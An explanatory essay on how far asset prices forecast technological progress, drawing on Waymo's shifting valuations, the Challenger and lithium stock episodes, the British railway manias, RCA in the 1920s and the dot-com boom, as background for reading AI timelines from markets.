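# What self-driving car valuations reveal about markets as forecasters of AI capability

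## How a company's price contains a forecast

In 2009, Google began the self-driving car project that became Waymo, and since the mid-2010s investors and analysts have put prices on Waymo and its rivals. These companies earn little today, so nearly all of their price depends on expected future earnings, which involve guesses about whether the technology will work, how soon, and who will profit from it. Those guesses can now be compared with what happened, which makes the industry a useful test of how well financial markets forecast technology. This matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers treat share prices and interest rates as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy or human prospects as much as the industrial revolution did.

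Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, shows why such readings are difficult. Estimates of its value fell by more than four fifths between 2018 and 2020, while its technology came closer to paying customers. In 2018, when Waymo had no driverless service open to the public, the bank Morgan Stanley suggested that it was worth $175 billion. In March 2020 outside investors bought into the company for the first time. Waymo declined to discuss the price, but the Financial Times put the value of the whole company at $30 billion, according to Verdict. Seven months later, on 8 October, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, Arizona (Waymo, 2020).

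### Shares, funding rounds and analysts' models

A valuation is a company's total worth, as implied by either a price or a calculation. Part of the gap comes from comparing one kind with the other.

A publicly traded company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Only a small fraction of the shares change hands on any day, so the latest buyers and sellers determine the value of everyone's shares. Waymo is part of Alphabet and has no share price of its own, so anyone who wants to infer its value from the stock market has to guess how much of Alphabet's price is due to it.

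A private company gets its valuation from a funding round, in which it sells new shares to a few investors at a price they negotiate. In the March 2020 round, Waymo (2020) announced $2.25 billion from a group led by the investment firm Silver Lake and two large funds, with Alphabet also taking part. *Waymo Confirms $16 Billion Round At $126 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026) gives the February 2026 price as $126 billion "post-money", which means it includes the $16 billion of new cash. Investors therefore valued the existing business at $110 billion, close to the figure Fortune (2026) had reported beforehand. Fortune's sources expected Alphabet to supply about $13 billion of the new cash. If they were right, outside investors paid about $3 billion for 2.4% of the company, and that purchase helped set the valuation of the whole company.

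To gauge how much of Waymo's $126 billion valuation was forecast, Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, compared it with the accounts of the Alphabet division that includes Waymo. The division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. At that pace, the valuation equals about 85 years of the whole division's revenue.

An analyst's model estimates a company's value without anyone buying a stake. The analyst, usually at a bank, projects the company's revenue and costs and works out what the resulting profits would be worth today. These estimates can vary widely. The bank UBS valued Waymo at anywhere from $25 billion to $135 billion, with $75 billion as its central case, according to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo Could Hit $114 Billion In Revenue By 2030*.

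Even one analyst may have several figures for the same business at once. In August 2018 Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak raised his price target for Alphabet, the level he thought its shares should reach, from $1,325 to $1,515. Business Insider's *Alphabet could surge 20%* (2018) quoted his explanation that the new method would "more fully incorporate Waymo". Yet the target included only $45 billion for Waymo. Nowak thought the unit could be worth $175 billion, and he believed that Alphabet's actual share price gave it "little value", as *Google-Parent Alphabet Gets Price-Target Hike On Waymo Prospects* (2018) reported. The famous $175 billion was therefore the highest of three figures for Waymo that month, and nobody had paid it. The drop to $30 billion is much smaller when measured from $45 billion.

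### Working the price backwards

Investors value money today more than the same amount later. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which they mark down money they expect to receive. At 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today, and $1 trillion due in twenty years is worth about $149 billion.

For a company whose fortunes hang on one uncertain success, a simple formula combines the main ingredients:

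V = p × S / (1 + r)^T

Here V is the valuation today, p the chance of success, S what the company would be worth on succeeding, r the discount rate and T the number of years to wait. Failure counts as zero. (Since p already covers the chance of failure, r should not include it a second time.) To get a date out of a price, one solves for T:

T = ln(p × S / V) / ln(1 + r)

If success would make Waymo worth $1 trillion and investors discount at 10%, each valuation would imply the waiting time shown in the table.

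| Chance of success | Years to wait if V is $175 billion | Years to wait if V is $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.3 | 36.8 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 29.5 |
| 25% | 3.7 | 22.2 |

An investor who is certain of success in 18.3 years and an investor who sees a one-in-four chance of it in under four years would pay the same $175 billion. The expected date cannot be worked out from the price alone, because one price gives one equation with four unknowns. Two of them, p and S, cannot be separated even in principle because they enter only as a product, so a 50% chance of $1 trillion is worth as much as a certain $500 billion. The discount rate matters about as much as any other unknown. With success certain, the 18.3 years become 35.7 at a rate of 5%, and 12.5 at 15%.

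A change in price is just as hard to interpret. If delay alone caused the drop from $175 billion to $30 billion, the delay was 18.5 years. If the wait had stayed at 11 years, the drop could mean that the chance of success had fallen from 50% to under 9%. It could also mean that the prize had shrunk to $171 billion, or that the investors of 2020 had never agreed with Morgan Stanley.

Analysts can explain why they changed an estimate. When Nowak cut the $175 billion estimate to $105 billion in September 2019, he told clients that he had underestimated how long safety drivers would stay in the cars, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019). A traded price comes without an explanation, and it combines the assumptions of many people who may not agree on any of them.

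The formula also overstates the value in one respect, because it leaves out what the owners have to spend while they wait. Losses of $5 billion a year for eleven years would reduce today's value by about $32 billion.

### Four things a price might forecast

"Success" could mean several things here. A forecast about a technology company could concern its capability, its deployment, the revenue of its industry, or the profit the company keeps, and shareholders get paid only out of that profit.

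Capability is what a system can do. Waymo says the first ride in a self-driving car on public roads was taken by a blind man in Austin, Texas, in October 2015. Deployment is how widely a capability is in paid use, measured in vehicles, rides, miles or cities. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix five years after the Austin ride. In 2020, before that opening, only 5 to 10% of Waymo's rides were driverless, and only a select group who had signed confidentiality agreements could take them. A person asking in 2018 when driverless cars would arrive could have been asking about capability or deployment.

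The step from revenue to profit can be just as large. Imagine investors who correctly foresee that, in fifteen years, robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver or safety driver on board) will work in every big city and operators will collect $200 billion a year in fares. They expect one company to take 60% of the fares and keep a quarter of that as profit, or $30 billion a year. At twenty times yearly profit, the company would be worth $600 billion. Instead, ten companies split the market evenly and undercut one another until each keeps only 5% of its fares as profit. Each then earns $1 billion a year and is worth $20 billion. The investors correctly forecast capability, deployment and industry revenue, but still paid thirty times what the company turned out to be worth. Someone who saw only the share price collapse might wrongly conclude that robotaxis had failed.

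In *Everybody's Working On It* (2018), a blogger responding to the $175 billion estimate raised this objection, doubting that any company would "win" the race and collect monopoly profits when so many were developing the same technology.

### Why prices might be right, and what can keep them wrong

The case for trusting prices rests on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information and are therefore hard to beat. Prices come to reflect information because investors trade on it for profit. Investors who learn that a company is worth more than its price buy shares, which pushes the price up. Those who learn that it is worth less can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. They keep the difference if the price has fallen. Such trades continue until little profit remains.

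Under the hypothesis, prices use available information well, but they can still be wrong. A price in 2018 could have made the best possible use of everything people knew and still have looked absurd two years later, just as fair odds on a horse remain fair when the horse loses. One bad forecast therefore doesn't disprove the hypothesis. Testing it over many prices is also difficult because of what economists call the joint hypothesis problem. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) explains that an economist who finds abnormal returns may have found a market error or may have used a poor model of normal returns.

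The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that markets cannot be perfectly efficient. If prices reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would gather it. Some mispricing has to remain for research to be profitable.

Mispricing can be large. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) examined why arbitrage, which is trading to profit from a wrong price and tends to correct it, can fail. Unlike the textbook version, arbitrage in practice needs capital and is usually risky, and a fairly small number of specialists do it with other people's money. Suppose a fund sells short, at $100, a share that it rightly thinks is worth $50. If the share rises to $200 before it falls, the fund has lost $100 on each one. Its clients may then take their money out just when the opportunity is best, which forces the fund to buy the shares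 back and drives the price higher still. Shleifer and Vishny warned that arbitrage can stop working in extreme circumstances, when prices are far from underlying value.

These limits to arbitrage help explain how a bubble, a rise in prices beyond what informed expectations of profit would justify, could last even if many traders recognised it. People often dispute whether a given boom was a bubble, but not that prices sometimes soar and then crash. *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* traces this pattern through the recorded history of organised markets, starting long before anyone proposed that markets were efficient.

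A private company's price is even harder to read as a forecast. Outsiders generally can't sell the company short because they have no shares to borrow. Pessimists can only stay out of a funding round, so optimists set the price.

### Two cases where prices revealed a technical fact

Share prices have nonetheless pointed to technical facts that the public did not know. The best-documented example came after the space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, shortly after launch. Its four main contractors were listed companies. Rockwell International made the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters. The next morning, the New York Times reported that there were no ideas yet about the cause.

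*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines trading in the stocks of four shuttle contractors after the 1986 Challenger explosion. Thirteen minutes after the explosion, a surge of sell orders led the New York Stock Exchange to halt trading in Morton Thiokol. The other three stocks kept trading, fell sharply, and then recovered much of the loss. By the close, Morton Thiokol was down 11.86% and the others were down between 2% and 3.3%. In June, a presidential commission blamed the O-ring seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters.

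Morton Thiokol relied on NASA for 18% of its sales, against 9 to 12% at the other companies, but Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this greater dependence would justify a fall of only about 4.5%. They also found that the day's loss in market value, $200 million, roughly equalled what the disaster went on to cost the company. That match depends on their assumption of a 10% profit margin on repair work and on a contract for which the company stopped bidding. Profits forgone on these two make up most of the estimated cost, and a 5% margin would reduce the total to about $112 million.

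Nobody knows how the information got into the price. Maloney and Mulherin found no recorded insider sales that day, and everyone who sold in the minutes before the halt avoided a combined total of only about $114,000 in losses. NASA and Morton Thiokol had known of the problem for at least a year, and the company's engineers had recommended that morning that NASA postpone the launch. Yet Maloney and Mulherin found no sign of the danger in the share price before the explosion, either that day or around earlier launches, and the stock was slightly up shortly before lift-off.

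Armen Alchian's inference about the hydrogen bomb is an older and shakier story. In the early 1950s Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, wanted to know which metal went into the new bomb. Colleagues who knew would not tell him, so he looked up which companies produced the candidates, including lithium, beryllium and thorium, and followed their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America stood out. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days his superiors told him to withdraw it. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested its first lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo.

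No copy of the memorandum survives, so Newhard reconstructed the exercise from old newspaper price lists in *The stock market speaks* (2014). Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.125 to $8.875 in the two months before the test, gained another 28% in March, and ended 1954 up 461%. Newhard also tracked three producers of rival metals, whose shares rose between 61% and 64% that year. He thinks this confirms Alchian's result.

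The record supports a weaker claim. Alchian recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, but the shares finished 1953 at $5.125 and reached $13 only in March, after the test. Lithium was also not much of a secret by then. *Popular Science* had speculated about it in 1952, and on 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal called it the key to a new hydrogen bomb. The company's ordinary business was booming too, with profit of $113,071 for the first nine months of 1953, up from $16,446 a year earlier. Struby tested the late-1953 prices that Alchian could have seen and found a rise of more than 20% between August and December. The rise was statistically significant for about a month, but the result weakened when the baseline period ended in June instead of July. When the baseline also included data from later in 1954, the rise was mostly not significant until late March of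 that year.

Lithium also illustrates the gap between revenue and profit, since the company's sales doubled in 1955 while its profit fell by 42%. Investors who bought at the end of 1954 were right about the metal and the trend in demand, but they paid about 71 times that year's earnings and about 33 times what the company would earn in its best year before 1960.

### Why a date is harder

Both cases probably make markets look somewhat better than they are, since researchers are less likely to write a paper about an episode in which share prices pointed to the wrong contractor. Maloney and Mulherin cite similar findings for airline crashes, though, so Challenger was not a pure fluke. Even taken at face value, these were easier problems than predicting when a future technology will arrive.

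In 1986 and 1954, some people already knew all or most of the answer, and trading could spread what they knew. In 2018, no engineer knew when Waymo would open to the public. Pooling many people's opinions may well improve a forecast, but it cannot reveal a fact that nobody knows yet.

The traders were also choosing among a few named companies. Comparing four contractors on the same afternoon cancels out most of the factors that affect all of them alike, including the discount rate. Inferring a date is harder because it has to come from the level of a single price, which combines the discount rate, the chance of success, the size of the payoff and the time until it arrives.

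It was also harder to profit from a correct forecast about Waymo. Anyone who sold Morton Thiokol in the first minutes was better off within the hour, but a sceptic about Waymo in 2018 would have had to wait years and had no Waymo shares to sell short. Shorting Alphabet would have been mostly a bet against Google's advertising business, and if Nowak was right, Alphabet's price included little value for Waymo anyway.

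## Railway shares in the 1830s and 1840s

No one yet knows what early investors in driverless cars will earn, but the returns on Britain's first railways are on record. Railway shares boomed twice, about ten years apart, and critics called both booms reckless. Investors in the first boom waited years and then earned a decent return. Their success gave confidence to investors in the second, who lost heavily even though the new lines opened and the public used them.

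### The boom that paid

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first modern passenger line, opened in 1830, and promoters soon set out to copy it. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) reports that Parliament authorised 59 new railways with about £36.4 million of capital in the mid-1830s. National output was then about £500 million a year.

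Investors paid for their shares in instalments. Someone who subscribed for a £50 share might put down £2, and the company would then "call" for another £3 or £5 every few months while it built the line. Anyone who refused to pay risked a lawsuit or the loss of the shares. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that investors therefore paid most of the money after the excitement had died down, during several years of depression and financial panic.

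Two leading economists doubted that many railways would pay. In 1836 John Stuart Mill thought it "absurd to suppose" that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton railways could do so, and in 1837 John Ramsay McCulloch doubted that even half of the projects would pay an adequate dividend for a long time to come. They had good reason for doubt, since the evidence of demand came mostly from a single 30-mile line and construction ended up costing about twice the estimates. Share prices were consistent with their view for some years. In January 1840 the stock market valued a group of major railways, excluding three large lines on the best routes, at £14.9 million, although shareholders had put in £18.0 million. Some owners paid other people to take their shares to escape future calls for capital.

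Established railways then became profitable, paying dividends of 4.3% on shareholders' paid-in capital in early 1843 and 7.3% by July 1847, while government bonds yielded about 3%. Odlyzko follows one £50 share in the London and Southampton, which had become the London and South Western. An owner who also took up every new share on offer had paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and held shares worth £172. By late 1844 the dividends came to 9.7% a year on the money invested, a higher return than on most lines.

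Investors could absorb a doubling of costs because promoters had promised such high returns and the revenue forecasts were fairly good. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) adds up the 1836 estimates for six railways and their 1843 results. The lines cost £11.6 million instead of the estimated £5.7 million, but their profit of £520,000 was only 11% below the forecast. Their return of 4.5% was well short of the 10.3% forecast but still beat government bonds.

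### The boom that did not

By 1845 the companies that had survived the first boom seemed to prove the critics wrong. When The Times attacked the new enthusiasm that autumn, one observer replied that the older companies were "triumphant successes". Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The country had little more than 2,000 miles in service at the time.

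Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, built a weekly share index of the railways that were already running when the boom began. It rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 on 8 August 1845, then fell to 734 by the end of 1850. An index of other large companies stood at 1,158 at the railway peak and 1,126 at the end of 1850. Railway construction spending peaked two years after share prices, at £43.9 million in 1847, or 7.3% of that year's GDP.

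The table, from Odlyzko's figures, shows the industry before and after each boom.

| Year | Miles in service | Capital invested (£ million) | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1834 | 298 | 5.4 | no figure | no figure |
| 1843 | 2,044 | 67.5 | 4.5 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 88.5 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 245.8 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 348.1 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

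Traffic grew quickly, and revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the capital invested nearly tripled. Operating costs took about half of the revenue, so the industry earned roughly 2.6% on its total investment in 1850, less than government bonds had paid before the boom. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had started at £50 and risen to £120. At the end of 1849 they were worth £20, and she doubted that the company would pay a dividend.

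The crash also wiped out much of what investors had gained from the first boom. Most of the lines in Campbell's index dated from the 1830s, and by the end of 1850 they were worth 27% less than in January 1843, partly because their directors had spent heavily on branch lines and takeovers. The 1830s boom was therefore a success for investors who sold in 1845, but much less clearly so for those who kept their shares.

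### Odlyzko's revenue test

Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have used public figures and ordinary arithmetic to work out that the planned railways would not pay. He compares the revenue investors needed with the revenue the country could plausibly supply.

Odlyzko first estimates that people expected railway investment to reach £200 million to £400 million by about 1850. The lower figure is based on capital already raised or authorized. Lines in service had raised £71 million, lines under construction had authority to raise £51 million, and Parliament approved another £95 million of share capital in 1846. The total is £217 million, assuming no cost overruns. The higher figure is based on the expectations of enthusiasts, who thought railways would replace most of the turnpikes, the country's main toll roads. That implied at least 20,000 miles of track, which would cost £400 million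 at the promoters' usual figure of £20,000 a mile.

Shareholders hoped for dividends of 10%, which a few of the best lines already paid. To pay that, the industry would have to make £20 million to £40 million a year in profit. If running costs took only a third of revenue, an optimistic assumption, revenue would have to equal 15% of capital, or £30 million to £60 million a year. Actual revenue in 1845 was about £6 million. £60 million was as much as the national government collected in taxes, and over 10% of GDP.

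Odlyzko estimates what the public would spend by using the method of the "traffic takers", specialists who forecast demand on behalf of railway promoters. They counted the stagecoach passengers on a route and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many. Several of their assumptions were wrong, but the errors largely cancelled out, and by 1845 revenue on the lines of the 1830s was close to what they had predicted.

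Odlyzko applies the method to the whole country. The government taxed coaches by capacity, and the statistician George Porter used the 1834 tax records to calculate that coaches could provide 597 million passenger-miles a year. At 60% full, they supplied 358 million. Doubling that and charging the usual two old pence a mile (240 to the pound) gives just under £6 million a year. Odlyzko adds about £1 million for Scotland, which Porter had left out, then subtracts the same amount because the authorised railways were only about half as long as the turnpikes. Goods traffic in 1845 earned £56 for every £100 from passengers, so he adds another £3 million or so, for a total of about £9 million.

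The traffic takers' separate forecasts for the new and existing lines added up to at least £24 million. The forecasts could not all come true, and Odlyzko suspects that the traffic takers counted the same travellers for rival lines.

In 1851 the railways took in £14.4 million, 60% more than his ceiling. Odlyzko acknowledges the gap. The traffic takers assumed a single jump in traffic followed by no growth, and goods revenue reached £6.9 million instead of £3 million. He argues in his defence that the only forecasting method with a good record gave impossible answers for the network as a whole, which should have made investors investigate further. This does not prove that the money could not be found, but actual revenue was still less than half of the £30 million at the bottom of his range.

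The argument depends heavily on the 10% dividend. On the same cost assumption, paying investors 5% on £217 million would have required only about £16 million of revenue, and the railways came within about 12% of that. The test is therefore strong evidence that the common hopes were absurd, but weaker evidence against investors who wanted only a modest return. Even they should have been worried by the £9 million estimate available at the time.

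At least one contemporary, the science writer Dionysius Lardner, published a version of this calculation in the Edinburgh Review in October 1846. Existing lines needed annual revenue of about £3,000 a mile to make a 5% profit. For 9,000 miles of railway to do as well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year, and the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Lardner then dropped the subject and did not advise anyone to sell. Odlyzko found only one British editor who seemed to notice the passage, and at least two Americans who understood it. The boom's most powerful critics, including The Times and the Economist, took the profits for granted and mainly feared that construction would drain money from the rest of the economy.

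Most investors believed that traffic on the early lines had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". That was true of passenger numbers but not of revenue. In the first half of 1843, the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than forecast, but they travelled 20% less far on average and paid 35% less per mile, so passenger revenue was below forecast.

Odlyzko considers the argument conclusive only from mid-1846, but share prices had peaked the summer before. His case that investors were wrong to keep committing money in 1846 and 1847 is therefore stronger than his case that prices were too high in August 1845.

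### The case for the investors

Economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner reject the idea that foolish amateurs drove the boom. Promoters had to give Parliament lists of share subscribers and their occupations. Using these lists, Campbell and Turner found that merchants pledged 30.7% of the capital, while clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors, pledged 1.2%. The 3,248 people who subscribed both early in the boom and near its peak pledged nearly half of the total.

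These figures probably understate the role of small investors. The second list covers only people who pledged £2,000 or more, and neither list shows who bought the shares later. In any case, Odlyzko's complaint is that well-informed people, including Mill and Charles Darwin, failed to do the calculation, so his argument does not depend on the investors being ignorant.

Campbell's work on prices is a more direct challenge. If investors had been irrationally keen on railways, they would have paid more for a railway share than for a comparable share in a bank or a canal. Campbell compared the dividend yields of about 42 companies in each of 417 weeks between 1843 and 1850, allowing for differences in size and risk. Dividend yield is the yearly dividend divided by the share price, so a low yield means an expensive share. Railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 of those weeks. But a share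 is worth more if its dividend is about to rise, and railway dividends did rise. The overpricing disappeared once Campbell allowed for several years of the dividend growth that followed.

Campbell also found that companies with low dividend yields tended to raise their dividends faster over the next few years, with little sign of faster growth after that. He calls this "myopic rationality" because investors priced shares sensibly given what they expected, but their expectations were apparently reliable only in the short run.

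### Where the two accounts disagree

Much of the evidence on the two sides is compatible because it concerns different railways and different periods. Campbell's regressions cover established railways that were paying dividends. They leave out the new lines, whose prices he treats separately and which are central to Odlyzko's calculation. A railway share could be priced in line with a bank share, given the next few years' dividends, and still be a terrible investment over twenty years.

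The main dispute is whether investors could have foreseen more than they did. Campbell attributes the collapse to the economic slowdown, the huge growth of the network and the discovery of false accounts, and thinks these were hard to predict. He is persuasive about the slowdown and the accounts, but less so about the network, because Parliament authorised the new lines in public and newspapers printed tables of the capital they would need.

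Two episodes suggest how far ahead investors were looking. Share prices peaked in August 1845 and dividends only in July 1847, so investors were not simply projecting the latest dividend forward. In August 1846 the chairman of the London and North Western Railway told shareholders that he personally doubted the company could keep up its dividend, and within two days the price fell from about £235 to £223. Two months later Lardner published figures suggesting that dividends across the whole industry were at risk, and Odlyzko finds that investors ignored them. This fits Campbell's description of short-sighted investors well and also supports Odlyzko's view that they overlooked important public information.

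Short-sightedness of this kind leaves most of a share's value to guesswork. At a discount rate of 5%, a share that pays the same dividend forever gets only about a quarter of its value from the first six years. (A further explanation, from the economists Pástor and Veronesi, is that investors demand higher returns as a new technology spreads through the economy, but Campbell and Turner (2010), in *The Greatest Bubble in History*, found little evidence for it in this case.)

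### The right technology at the wrong price

The investors of 1845 were right that railways would transform transport, and even their wilder ideas about the size of the network eventually proved close. Britain had about 24,000 miles of railway in the early 1920s. Railway revenue passed £109 million in 1905, compared with the £60 million implied by the most optimistic plans of the 1840s, though the economy was much larger by then.

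Investors' timing was far worse. They had been counting on profits of around £28 million a year by about 1850, but profit did not reach that level until 1875. At a discount rate of 5%, a profit that arrives 25 years late loses about 70% of its value. In 1846 the merchant and politician James Morrison had suggested that the railways might earn £28 million a year, or 5% on £560 million of capital, in "some 20 or 30 years". Capital reached £560 million in 1872.

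Shareholders also misjudged how much of the benefit they would keep. The traffic takers' forecasts for the lines authorised in 1845 implied a return of 7%, which left much less room for error than the promises of the 1830s. By Odlyzko's estimate, construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30 to 40% below forecast. For every £100 of planned capital, promoters had expected about £11.40 of revenue and £7 of profit. With these errors, shareholders put in £150 and earned about £3.70, a return of 2.5%.

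Competition accounted for part of the missing revenue. The promoters of a branch to Harrogate had forecast £20,000 a year, expecting it to be the only line serving the town. Three lines ended up serving Harrogate, and the branch took in £10,557 after costing four times its estimate. It belonged to the York and North Midland, the railway in which Charlotte Brontë held shares. A committee of the company's shareholders later calculated that its lines authorised before 1845 returned 7.65% after interest, those authorised in 1845 returned 4.15%, and those authorised in 1846 returned 0.07%.

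## Radio shares in the 1920s and internet shares in the 1990s

Americans who bought radio shares in the 1920s or internet shares in the 1990s often did not know how the companies would earn money, whereas railway promoters in the 1840s knew they would charge for passengers and freight. Both technologies spread quickly and both groups of investors lost heavily, but economists still disagree about whether the investors made a mistake.

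### Radio: one company's shares from 1926 to 1986

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was the leading American radio company of the 1920s. It sold sets, held patents and formed the National Broadcasting Company, a network of stations, in 1926. According to American Heritage, radio had brought in more than $80 million of sales by the middle of the decade. It was much less clear who would profit from broadcasting. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch, describes department stores that ran stations at a loss to attract shoppers, while RCA began broadcasting to sell more sets.

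An RCA share cost $43 in January 1926, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch, or $8.60 after adjusting for the five-for-one split in 1929. Taylor's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties* puts the split shares at $114.75 in September 1929, a thirteenfold rise, and at $2.625 in May 1932, a 98% fall from the September 1929 price.

Radio itself kept spreading. The 1930 census found a set in about 40% of American homes, and the 1940 census found one in more than 80%. Time reported that RCA made a profit of $1.95 million in the third quarter of 1937, mostly from selling sets and airtime. Its shares cost about $8 at the time.

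Shareholders waited a long time for their part of it. RCA had never paid a dividend on its common shares when their price peaked. The Radio Annual (1938) dates the first one, of 20 cents, to 21 December 1937. For anyone who had bought at the peak eight years earlier, that was 0.17% of the purchase price. In the first quarter of 1951, according to Radio Age (1951), the company earned 80 cents a share. At that rate it would earn $3.20 a year, so buyers at the peak had paid about 36 times the annual earnings per share of more than two decades later.

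Goldfarb and Kirsch find that RCA's share price, adjusted for dividends, did not regain its 1929 level until the 1960s. By then RCA was making most of its money from television, so the recovery owed a lot to a product other than radio. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 at $66 a share. The shares had split three for one since 1929, so this was $198 for each 1929 share, a gain of about 1% a year over 57 years, before dividends and inflation.

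### Whether investors in the 1920s overpaid for inventions

RCA was the most famous share of its day, and it may be a poor guide to how investors treated new technology in general. In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, Nicholas (2008) studied this question more broadly, using stock market valuations of American companies between 1910 and 1939. He separated a company's physical capital, such as factories, from its "knowledge capital", which he measured through its patents. This let him estimate how much extra investors paid for patents and how that premium changed from decade to decade.

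Investors valued knowledge capital significantly more in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and Nicholas concludes that they were responding to better inventions. Nicholas (2004) had already found, in *Why Schumpeter was Right*, that 21% of the patents his sample of companies obtained between 1920 and 1928 were still cited in patents granted between 1976 and 2002. The crash provides stronger evidence, because if a craze for inventions had driven the boom, patents should then have lost more of their value than factories did. Nicholas found no significant change in their relative value.

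This test can only show relative value. If investors had overpaid for patents and factories in the same proportion, the ratio between them would have looked sensible both before and after their prices collapsed. *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s* offers some evidence of a general craze. It finds that the prices of individual shares moved together more than their shared business prospects would justify, as one would expect if uninformed buyers were chasing a set of favourites. Nicholas makes a good case that investors could tell inventive companies from others, but his result doesn't settle whether the whole market was too high in 1929.

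### Internet shares and online shopping

The internet boom is usually dated from 9 August 1995, when the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, closed that day at 1,005. Goldfarb and Kirsch give its peak as 5,132, on 10 March 2000, and by 23 September 2002 it was back at 1,185. The 77% fall wiped out $4.4 trillion, and after inflation the index did not recover until January 2018. Shares in companies whose whole business was the internet rose and fell more sharply. An index of 400 of these companies rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000 and lost 80% in the next nine months.

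In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys traded at $86 a share, which valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us. eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, an amount Toys "R" Us could bring in in a day. Toys "R" Us made a profit of $376 million that year, while the head of eToys boasted of losing money "fast on purpose" to build the brand.

These figures allow a rough version of the revenue test that Odlyzko applied to the railways. To justify its valuation on the same terms as Toys "R" Us, eToys needed to earn about $508 million a year immediately. If its shareholders were willing to wait ten years and discounted at 10%, it needed to earn $1.3 billion a year by 2010, three and a half times what the established chain was earning. That was possible, but toys are a low-margin business and eToys had no profits. Its shares fell to $6.25 by November 2000 and then to nine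 cents, and it closed in March 2001.

Forecasts for online shopping as a whole were also too high, though by much less. In 1999 the research firm Forrester predicted that Americans would spend about $184 billion online in 2004. The Census Bureau counted about $69 billion that year, and online sales reached the predicted level around 2011. The two organisations did not count exactly the same purchases, but the gap is too large for that to explain. At a discount rate of 10%, a seven-year delay removes about half of an investment's value, so it cannot explain a loss of nearly everything.

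eToys shareholders lost money mainly because they backed the wrong company. Online selling helped destroy Toys "R" Us, which collapsed in 2018, but Goldfarb and Kirsch note that its customers went to general retailers such as Amazon and Walmart. In *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, an interview in the University of Maryland's magazine Maryland Today, Goldfarb blamed logistics for the crash. During the 1999 Christmas season, shipping parcels proved so complicated that some firms could not yet sell profitably online.

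### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Investors in telecommunications companies relied on a different forecast. In the late 1990s many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or increasing 12.55-fold each year. Odlyzko looked into the origin of the claim in 2010 and linked it to executives at UUNet, which ran one of the main long-distance networks, and at its owner, WorldCom.

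The claim had once been roughly true. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at the telephone company AT&T, estimated traffic on the main American networks from whatever data they could find. Traffic was 16.3 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 and about 1,500 two years later, so it had doubled roughly every three and a half months. Growth then slowed to about one doubling a year. The table compares their estimates with the traffic the popular claim would have implied from 1996 onwards.

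| End of year | Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000, the claim was off by a factor of more than a thousand. Coffman and Odlyzko had published their first estimates in October 1998, about seventeen months before share prices peaked, so anyone who looked could have found a correction.

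Investors had some excuse, because the government had closed its own network, the main source of public traffic data, in 1995, and the private companies that took over would not release theirs. But simple arithmetic could have made them suspicious. CAIDA's *what happened instead of measurement*, notes from a group that measures the internet, calculates that doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by 16 million. To produce that much, 500 million people would each have had to use a fast connection day and night. Most users at the time had slow modems and went online for about an hour a day.

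The companies that built networks for this imaginary traffic buried far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and billions of dollars' worth was still unused in 2009. Yet real traffic was roughly doubling every year, and it rose at least thirteenfold over the four years in the table. As with railway passengers in the 1840s, investors were right that traffic would grow, but they paid for much faster growth than occurred.

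### Why sceptics could not push prices down

Many people thought internet shares were too expensive. Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, argue that prices could fail to reflect this view because the shares were so hard to sell short.

Suppose 100 investors each want at most one share in a company, and their opinions of its worth are spread evenly between $1 and $100. If only 20 shares are on sale, the 20 most optimistic investors buy them at about $80, although the average opinion is about $50. As in a private funding round, the optimists set the price. The more investors disagree, the further the price rises above the average opinion.

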